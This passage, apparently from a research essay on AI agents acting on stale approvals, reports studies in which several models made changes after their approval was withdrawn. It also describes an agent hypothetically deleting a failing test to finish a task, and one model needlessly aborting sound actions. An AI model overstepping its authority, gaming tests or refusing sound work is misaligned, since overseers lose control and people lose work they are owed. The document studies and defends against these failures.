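The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, so checking its version could not show that the approval was gone. Terraform's check has the same weakness when a change leaves its record untouched.

A reservation doesn't remove the gap completely either. In the runs above, the manager withdrew the approval before the approval service had issued a permit. If the manager withdraws it afterwards, the permit still works until it expires, though the organisation can choose how long that is. In a speed test on cloud servers with 16 programs working on separate tickets, nearly every change finished within a 300-millisecond limit. When a program made one change at a time, the process typically took about 50 milliseconds from the first check to the finished change.

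### What five models did when their approval lapsed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice a lapsed approval without such a check. In 18 tasks on simulated business services, the agents used tools to read records, prepare a change and make it. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions changed.

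In some runs the agent got no signal of the change. In others, a notice of the change arrived with the results of the preparation, or the agent had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model did 36 runs of each kind. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task by making a change it no longer had permission to make.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
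| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused the other requests. The filter refused some tasks much more often than others, so Fable's results cover a selected group of tasks and are hard to compare with the rest.

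A notice worked very well for the three most capable models. It might have helped Qwen more if Qwen had waited for it. In 12 of its 15 unauthorised completions with a notice, Qwen sent the change together with the preparation request, before the notice could arrive.

The status tool helped most when the model used it often. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12 and improved much less. Qwen never looked it up. But GPT's habit may depend on the task. In a separate test, GPT, Sonnet and Fable had a status command available while they fixed software bugs and published the results, but none of them used it before first trying to publish. When nothing checked the approval at publication, they published all 12 times even though the approval had been withdrawn. The code they published passed every test.

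In 14 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent would have found the change if it had checked again with its ordinary tools. In the other 22, the approval or the run itself had been cancelled, and the agent had no way to find out.

| Model | Changes the agent could have discovered | Changes it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 14 | 15 of 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 of 14 | 21 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 14 | 17 of 22 |
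| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 14 | 21 of 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The right-hand column shows what happens when the service that makes the change doesn't check the approval. It is weak evidence about the agents' judgement, since even a perfectly careful agent would have gone ahead. The middle column is the fairer test of the agents. GPT, Sonnet and Fable together made an unauthorised change in 23 of their 39 runs in that column, although their instructions were to act only while the conditions held.

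LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person to approve an action and then carry it out without checking again. The model doesn't run between the approval and the action, so it has no chance to notice if circumstances have changed. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents built this way made 28 changes whose approval had lapsed during the pause. A check at the moment of action blocked all 28.

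Ordinary measures of success can hide these failures. On three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. GPT, Gemma, Sonnet and Fable all made the change anyway in every run, and the test's official scorer gave full marks because it checked only the final contents of the database.

The study is limited because each model attempted each task once per condition, the tasks were artificial, and an agent in ordinary use might not have such clear instructions about lapsed approvals. It does show that the agents were not simply reckless, since GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed. But GPT, which underadapted when it had no reason to check, overadapted in another test that showed the models the result of a validity check and let them only proceed or abort. It aborted all 54 sound actions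 because it could not repeat the check.

### Estimating how long an approval will last

Some systems change so quickly that an approval can be out of date by the time it is given. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies systems that adjust themselves continuously, such as a wireless network that changes its own settings, with a language model approving each adjustment. If the model takes two seconds to respond and the network updates four times a second, the approval is eight updates out of date when the system acts on it.

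Their *Freshness-Bounded Shield* estimates how many steps an approval will last:

**lifetime = distance to the limit / recent movement per step**

The simulated network has a limit of 0.10 on the share of data packets it loses. Suppose the current loss is 0.06 and has recently changed by 0.01 a step. The distance to the limit is 0.04, so the approval should last four steps. After eight steps, the approval would be void and the system would take a safer action instead (the next section covers the choice of fallback).

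Recent movement is a running average in which the latest change has a weight of one tenth. If the loss jumped from 0.06 to 0.09, the average would rise from 0.010 to 0.012. The loss would then be only 0.01 from the limit, so the lifetime would be less than one step. If the loss instead fell to 0.03, the average would also rise to 0.012, because the formula ignores direction. The lifetime would then be five whole steps, rather than the seven it would have been if the average had stayed at 0.010. The formula therefore treats a rapidly improving network as somewhat less predictable.

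Shraga and colleagues also set a maximum lifetime, and a minimum value for the movement so that a temporarily still reading doesn't produce an endless approval. Neither protects against a sudden jump. A reading that usually moves by 0.01 but leaps by 0.05 would cross the limit in one step, although the formula estimated four. The estimate would be a guarantee only if the system never moved faster than the figure in the formula, but that figure is an average, so the system can move faster.

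The researchers tested the shield in five simulators, including the wireless network, an online marketplace that repairs itself and a system that assigns computing jobs. At a delay of eight steps, 3.4 to 24.7 per cent of approvals had expired by the time the system used them. The shield reduced this to between 0 and 1.8 per cent.

A check can achieve a low rate of expired approvals by rejecting nearly everything, so its effect on performance also matters. Shraga and colleagues measured this effect only on the wireless network, using a score on which lower means worse. The network scored −960 both without any check and with the shield, which eliminated expired approvals there. A fixed deadline, which rejects every approval over a certain age, lowered the score to −1,200. Checking only the distance to the limit also eliminated expired approvals but lowered the score to −1,050.

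A fixed deadline gives an approval the same lifetime whether the reading behind it is far from its limit or about to cross it. A short deadline therefore voids many approvals that are still sound, while a long one lets through approvals whose premise no longer holds. But deadlines need no measurements, so they may be the only option when the premise is the client's state of mind.

These results are limited evidence about language models, because the approvals in the main test came from a program that was always right when it checked. The researchers never tested the shield together with a language model. They also kept each proposed action fixed and compared it with later states recorded by the simulator, which doesn't show what would have happened if the system had acted late or done something else. A step also represents a different length of time in each simulator.

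Faster approval would not always have helped. In the wireless network and one other simulator, the correct verdict had changed after a single step in nearly half of the cases, including some where the action went from unacceptable to acceptable, and longer delays made little difference. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight, so faster approval would have helped there.

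The shield works only for premises that can be measured against a limit. In the database move, it could work for free space on the new server. If the server had 300 gigabytes more than the copy needed and was losing 50 a day, the approval should be good for six days on that count. But the shield wouldn't work for the number of users on the old database, which goes from one on Tuesday to two on Wednesday when billing connects, with no measurement approaching a limit beforehand.

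Shraga and colleagues recommend that an approval based on any kind of premise record what the approver checked and when, the action it covers, a rule for when it expires or needs rechecking, and what to do if it has expired. Most approvals in practice, such as a "yes" in a message, contain none of this.

### The invoice from a blocked vendor

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes *EffectMatch*, a system that ties an approval to the state of the world in which somebody gave it. In the paper's example, a company approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, then puts the vendor on its blocklist before the agent acts. The agent's command is unchanged and it still has permission to update invoices, so a check on the command or on the agent's access rights would find nothing wrong.

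EffectMatch ties each approval to the source it came from, the current state of the task and the version of the plan. Blocking a vendor after its payment is approved changes the state of the task, so the approval no longer works. The approval also has an expiry date and covers only one attempt. EffectMatch marks it as used before the first lasting change, and it stays used if the program crashes, so the program can't pay the invoice again when it restarts.

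The approval also lists the lasting changes the action may make. EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction it can still undo, compares the actual changes with the list, and accepts them only if they match exactly. Suppose the database has a hidden rule that sends a notification whenever somebody marks an invoice as paid. If the approval doesn't list the notification, EffectMatch cancels the whole transaction.

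Comparing the tables a deletion removes with the tables approved for deletion could catch the billing case, even if nobody had listed the absence of other users as a premise. If Monday's approval listed only the application's tables, it would not match Friday's deletion, which would also remove the billing tables. This method requires being able to undo the deletion after seeing its effects, so it would not work for a command that destroys the data at once or for a payment that has already left the company.

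On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run finish and stopped every incorrect change that the researchers tested. The researchers chose the faults, so the result shows that the method can handle those kinds of error but doesn't show how many others it would miss. Someone other than the agent also has to write down the approved outcome in advance. Otherwise the agent could make the same mistake in both the approval and the action, and the two would match.

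### When irrelevant changes void an approval

The more facts an approval depends on, the more often a harmless change will void it. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another Terraform forum thread, a contributor points out that a plan can become stale without any meaningful change. For example, an engineer may only have told Terraform to start tracking an existing server, but this creates a new version of the record and voids every waiting plan.

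In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, some approvals were tied to the version of a whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read voided them. With all five models, when an agent got approval for two changes to one ticket and sent them together, the first change created a new version and voided the approval for the second. In the speed test, when 16 programs had permission to change the same ticket, only one succeeded each time, and allowing more time made no difference.

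The delay between approval and action makes this worse. Suppose an action takes place four days after it is approved, and any change to the company's records in the meantime voids the approval. If the records change at random about once every 20 days, 82 per cent of approvals will still be valid when the action is due. If they change five times a day, practically none will, and the client will have to approve again on Friday everything they approved on Monday.

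One answer is to tie an approval only to the facts that matter to the action. Santos-Grueiro compared this with tying approvals to a counter for the whole service, testing both on nine harmless changes and six that should have voided the approval. The counter stopped all 15 actions, while the fact-based approach stopped the six and let the nine proceed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, also suspend an agent only when a relevant policy or fact has changed, and keep it suspended until somebody authorises it again.

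This is clearly better when the designers know which facts are relevant, as they did in both studies. In the billing case, nobody knew. A broad rule that voided the approval after any change to the old database would have caught the new billing tables, while a narrow rule that covered only the application's tables would have missed them. Narrow rules reduce overadaptation but risk more underadaptation, like raising the threshold in the earlier example of 1,000 plans.

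The choice of rule can therefore depend on the step. In the database move, a narrow rule is enough for the copy because the agent can repeat it. A broad rule makes more sense for the deletion, at least for changes to the database itself.

Broad rules work only if people take the repeated requests seriously. A client who has confirmed ten harmless changes will probably confirm the eleventh without reading it. Terraform's error message makes this more likely because it reports that the plan is stale but not what has changed. The user who started the forum thread had to ask how to find out, and the contributor suggested making a new plan and comparing it with the old one line by line. A program could do that comparison and show the client that the billing system had started storing records in the database since Monday.

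## What should an agent do when it finds that its plan is stale?

An agent that suspects one of its plan's assumptions no longer holds may be mistaken, and it can do harm by stopping as well as by continuing. The right response depends on how reliable the warning is, how much of the plan the agent has carried out, which steps it can undo, and whether anyone can answer a question in time.

### Most alarms may be false

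Suppose an agent checks its plans 10,000 times, and the plan is stale in 2 per cent of those checks. Its detector catches 80 per cent of the stale plans and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Stale plan | Sound plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| No alarm | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, about 25 per cent, are correct. Sound plans outnumber stale ones by 49 to one, so most alarms are false even though the error rate on sound plans is low. An agent that abandoned its plan at every alarm would abandon a sound plan about three times out of four.

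The agent should therefore usually check the alarm first. If the detector reacted to unusual traffic on the old database, the agent can look up which systems have connected to it, and when. This check needs a different source of evidence from the one that triggered the alarm, as the stuck gauge at Buncefield showed.

If the second check has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors independently, it confirms 128 of the correct alarms and about 25 of the false ones, so about 84 per cent of confirmed alarms are correct. But the second check also misses 32 stale plans that the first had caught.

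Whether that matters depends on the step. In the earlier invented figures, a check costs 0.5, a needless stop costs 20, and deleting the database on a failed premise costs 10,000. Suppose also that a bad copy costs 100, and that a more careful second check misses 5 per cent of stale plans and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. The table gives the total cost over all 650 alarms, excluding the cost of stopping plans that really are stale.

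| Response to every alarm | Next step is the copy | Next step is the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 16,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Stop | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Verify, and stop if confirmed | 1,223 | 80,423 |

Verifying costs much less than any other response before the copy, but before the deletion it costs more than always stopping, because the eight stale plans that the second check misses cost 80,000. It would cost less than stopping only if the check missed fewer than about one stale plan in 170. An agent should still verify an alarm before a deletion, because the client will need to know what the agent found. But it should hold the deletion in the meantime, and one reassuring result may not be enough to go ahead.

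### Four responses

Suppose the agent confirms on Friday that billing uses the old database. It can continue with the plan, stop, adapt the remaining steps so they still serve the plan's purpose, or ask the client for new approval. It will often need to combine these, and the best combination changes as the move progresses.

| When the agent finds the connection | What happens if it just stops | Better response |
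|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | The move is late | Hold the plan and ask the client |
| After step 1 (writes stopped) | The application stays offline | Copy and redirect if billing doesn't use the application's tables; otherwise allow writes again; then ask |
| After step 2 (data copied) | The application stays offline | The same, without repeating the copy |
| After step 3 (application redirected) | The client pays for two servers | Hold the deletion and ask |
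| After step 4 (old database deleted) | Billing stays down | Tell the client at once and protect any backups |

The condition about the application's tables matters because billing might read them as well as store its own records. If it does, redirecting the application would leave billing reading data that was no longer being updated. The agent therefore has to find out what the connection is for.

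Some steps become harder to undo as time passes. After the copy, the agent can still allow writes to the old database, but the copy then becomes outdated and the agent has to make it again. After the redirection, customers' new records exist only on the new server. Going back would be easy in the first minute, but by Saturday morning it could lose a night's orders.

An agent that holds off on the deletion drops one approved step and adds nothing, so it needs no new permission. Moving the billing tables to the new server too might serve the client's purpose equally well, but another team runs billing, and the client never approved changes to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that permission for one way of reaching a goal doesn't necessarily cover another, because the two may use different resources and have different effects.

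To halt a plan, an agent may also need to do more than stop issuing commands. Zhou and Zhang point out that when one agent delegates work to another, the second may continue after the first changes its plan. If the database agent had asked a scheduling service to run the deletion at midnight, it would have to cancel that request. If it lost its connection halfway through a deletion, it would need to find out what had happened before trying anything else, since a retry might repeat an operation that had already succeeded.

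A request for fresh approval has to include the new fact, because the client's knowledge of the database dates from Monday. The agent might write: "Billing has been storing records in the old database since Wednesday. The application has moved and nothing has been deleted. Keeping the old server costs 40 a day. Shall I keep it until billing moves?" The client can answer this in a few seconds, and the only cost of waiting for an answer is 40 a day.

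### When stopping causes the harm

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost electricity and that videos showed several taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

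Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. City officials were urging people to stay off the streets, so Waymo paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over and park.

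One car that waits 20 seconds for an answer does little harm, but the wait grows quickly when many cars request help at once. Suppose ten people each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 30 a minute. If 40 requests arrive every minute, after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait ten minutes. Those cars also block other cars, which may then need help too. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

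Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts more weight on lost communication, because the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's account instead describes a backlog of requests, but it doesn't give their number or the length of the delays, so it doesn't show how much each problem contributed. In either case, the power cut led the cars to request help and made that help harder to get. Axios warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could be a danger in an earthquake, flood or fire.

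A *fallback* is what a system does when it must stop following its plan. In automated driving, the fallback is meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip. The car may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first.

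The definition concerns only the risk of a crash, so a car stopped in its lane can meet it while delaying an ambulance. Leaving the lane does not always reduce the risk either, and it didn't when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Fallbacks also depend on assumptions, such as that few other cars are stopping in their lanes, or that nothing is in the way of a car pulling over. In the database move, stopping after step 1 assumes that the application can stay offline until somebody replies.

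Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It chose to let the cars decide more for themselves in a situation it had defined in advance. This should shorten the queue, but fewer people will check the cars' decisions when the streets are least predictable.

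### Adapting to the purpose

Armies face the same problem when a unit loses touch with its headquarters. They usually prepare for it with a statement of the commander's intent, which explains the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can still serve it when the plan no longer applies. In the experiment by Shattuck and Woods described earlier, the written intent gave the company commanders enough information to handle both surprises, but their superiors accepted only about half of their responses.

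The case for letting subordinates adapt is that a plan can't cover every surprise, and the person on the spot often learns of a surprise first. In one of the two surprises, a company commander who followed the plan would have been attempting a mission that had become impossible. Some adaptation was necessary, so the low success rate is a reason to prepare people better, not to demand rigid obedience. But it is also a reason not to assume that an agent with a one-line statement of purpose will do what its principal would have wanted.

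The company commanders had worked for their superiors for anything from a week to 21 months, and those with more time did not seem to match them more often. With only 16 company commanders, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In some cases, the two commanders disagreed about the meaning of a standard term such as "delay".

A clear objective can also leave out coordination. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan told his brigades to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours and otherwise left them largely to themselves. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later acknowledged that he had given the brigades too much independence. An agent that moved the billing tables without telling the billing team could cause similar coordination problems.

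The principal can help by stating how to choose between competing aims. *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) tested this in a simulated law-enforcement task. It measured how well people understood their leader's intent by comparing their rankings of the possible courses of action with the leader's. The results supported the idea that making values explicit improves shared understanding.

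An organisation could test an agent before Friday by having the client and the agent each rank the same four responses to an invented surprise. On the usual measure of rank agreement, identical orders score 1, exactly reversed orders score −1, and orders that differ only by a swap of two neighbouring options score 0.8. The client might then add a sentence such as "Never risk live data, even if the move is a month late", and see whether the agent's ranking moved closer to the client's. A good score would show that the agent understood that surprise, but not that it would recognise a different one.

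### What the law of agency says

Courts have long had to decide what happens when circumstances change while one person is acting for another. In American law, an *agent* is a person who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, summarises the rules in its *Restatements*, which courts often follow although they are not statutes.

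Under section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an agent may do only what it can reasonably infer the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated and the facts the agent knows or should know when acting. Under section 109, the agent's authority ends or is suspended if it learns of a change in value or business conditions from which it should infer that the principal would no longer consent. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of an agent told to buy silver, whose price then doubles overnight.

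The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) describes the second edition as "completely superseded" but keeps its main idea. Section 2.02, quoted by Open Casebook, gives the agent authority for what the principal has designated or implied and for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The agent's understanding has to be reasonable "when the agent determines how to act", so the relevant moment in the database move is Friday, not Monday.

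Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. In the billing case, the client said nothing after Monday, but an agent that found billing's live records on Friday should conclude that the client would not want the deletion. Section 8.09 requires agents to stay within their authority and obey lawful instructions, so losing authority to delete the database doesn't give the agent authority to rebuild the billing system.

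The law does allow an agent to do more in an emergency. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* explains that an agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent substantial loss if the circumstances were unforeseen and the agent can't practicably reach the principal. In its example, a 1943 case, the American importer for a French champagne producer found a competitor using a label that infringed the producer's trademark. The contract required the importer to report such problems and recommend a response, but did not expressly allow it to sue. Germany was occupying France, so the importer couldn't ask the producer. The court let the importer sue to stop the competitor from using the label because this was essential to preserving the producer's property.

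Two recent papers apply these rules to AI. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) emphasises that the test of authority is reasonable belief. In its example, an agent given an urgent errand, with no instructions about how to carry it out, probably had implied authority to pay for an expensive courier. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent may sometimes have to seek clarification, and that inferring what the principal wants can mean departing from explicit instructions.

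The rules don't transfer directly to software. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship between persons, and a program is not a person with legal duties. A standard of reasonable belief also works partly because a court can question the agent afterwards and make somebody pay for a bad decision. The law and the software also have different aims. Under section 3.10, a principal's withdrawal of authority takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, which is fair to a human agent who acted in good faith. Commit-time authorization is meant to prevent the loss, so a database protected by it would refuse the deletion whether or not the agent knew about the withdrawal.

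### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describe how each company's models should behave. Neither document has a separate rule for plans whose premises have failed, but both contain relevant guidance.

OpenAI's Model Spec asks an assistant that works without real-time oversight to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope should cover the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause for clarification or approval. This helps if the client listed new users of the database as a reason to pause. Otherwise, the agent has to recognise that deleting billing's records is a side effect nobody accepted.

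Anthropic's constitution comes closer to weighing the downsides. It says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks, and asks Claude to look for ways to ask a question while continuing with other work, or to keep its choices reversible. It says a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. It also asks Claude to check consequential approvals against other available information, especially when an action is irrevocable. In the database move, that would mean finishing the safe steps and asking before the deletion.

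These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. In the tests of lapsed approvals described earlier, Claude and GPT models often made changes that their instructions no longer allowed.

### Can an agent use staleness to excuse anything?

The main objection to letting an agent act on its own judgment that its plan is stale is that the agent could justify almost any departure from its instructions. Most of a plan's premises are unwritten, so the agent can choose which ones to name, and in a long plan at least one is likely to be slightly false. Suppose a company tells a programming agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. The agent can't make one test pass, so it decides that the rule assumed the tests were correct, declares that assumption false and deletes the test. The agent may even believe this argument, since deleting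 the test would let it finish the task.

Someone else could also give the agent an excuse to depart from its plan. A document that the agent reads on Friday might contain a claim that the client has changed the plan and wants the data sent to another company. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that can inform an agent's decision from information that can grant it authority. The document may be a good reason to stop and ask, but it can't authorise the transfer.

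One reply is to let the agent suspend a plan on its own judgement but not replace it. If the programming agent declares the rule about tests void, it can only pause and ask the company. Likewise, an agent misled by one of the 490 false alarms would cause a delay but not carry out an unapproved plan. Agency law largely follows this pattern, since changed circumstances can end an agent's authority but expand it only within narrow limits.

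When the agent suspends a step, it must also suspend every later step that relies on the result. If it suspended only the copying step in the database move, the later deletion would destroy the only copy of the data, as could happen under PLANEX's rule for skipping steps. The agent can suspend the deletion alone because nothing else in the plan relies on it.

An agent could misuse its power to suspend a plan by stopping whenever it found a task difficult, which would block work indefinitely without breaking the rule. To discourage this, the principal can require the agent to name the failed premise, give its evidence and list the steps affected. A specific claim such as "Billing first connected on Wednesday at 2:10 p.m." is much easier to check than "circumstances have changed". The organisation can then review a sample of suspensions and measure how often they were justified. A low figure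 wouldn't prove bad judgement, because with the detector described above, even an honest agent would be wrong about most unverified alarms.

Suspending a plan is hardest to distinguish from replacing it when stopping leaves things in a bad state. If the agent has stopped the application's writes and then suspends the plan, restarting writes would end the outage, but the client never listed that as a step. Forbidding it would be odd, since it only reverses something the agent did. But a blanket permission to undo earlier steps would be unsafe, because reversing the redirection on Saturday morning could lose the night's orders. The best solution is for the client to approve the fallback along with the plan on Monday, perhaps by writing that the agent may restart writes at any time before step 3. The agent then chooses between two courses that the client has approved.

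### When nobody can answer

The rule costs most when the agent waits a long time for a reply. Suppose the agent stops writes at 10 p.m. on Friday and finds that the new server's disk is full. The client won't answer until 9 a.m. on Monday, 59 hours later. If the outage costs 100 an hour, waiting costs 5,900.

| Response | Chance of serious damage | Cost of that damage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
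| Wait until Monday | – | – | 5,900 |
| Restart writes to the old database | 5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Delete another team's files to make room | 30% | 50,000 | 15,000 |

With these invented figures, a strict ban on unapproved actions would cost the client about 5,400 more than letting the agent restart writes. But a general permission to act when nobody answers could also lead the agent to delete the other team's files, which would be much worse than waiting. The agent would estimate the chances itself, and if it were biased toward finishing the task, it might put the risk of deleting the files at 5 per cent, which would make deleting them look cheaper than waiting.

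An exception modelled on the emergency rule in agency law would allow the restart and forbid the deletion. The agent would first have to try to reach the client and record its attempts. It could then take only the smallest action needed to prevent a substantial loss, and only if somebody could reverse it later. Requiring reversibility is stricter than the legal rule, but this seems sensible for a program that can't be held responsible. Sometimes only an irreversible action could prevent a loss, such as destroying a leaking tank's contents before they ignite. The system's designers have to decide beforehand whether it may act alone in those cases.

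The emergency rule is also a poor substitute for planning, since a full disk and a client who doesn't work at weekends are both easy to foresee. The client could name a deputy on Monday, or schedule the move for a time when someone is available. A deputy who replied within an hour would reduce the cost of waiting from 5,900 to 100, which is less than the expected cost of letting the agent restart writes on its own.
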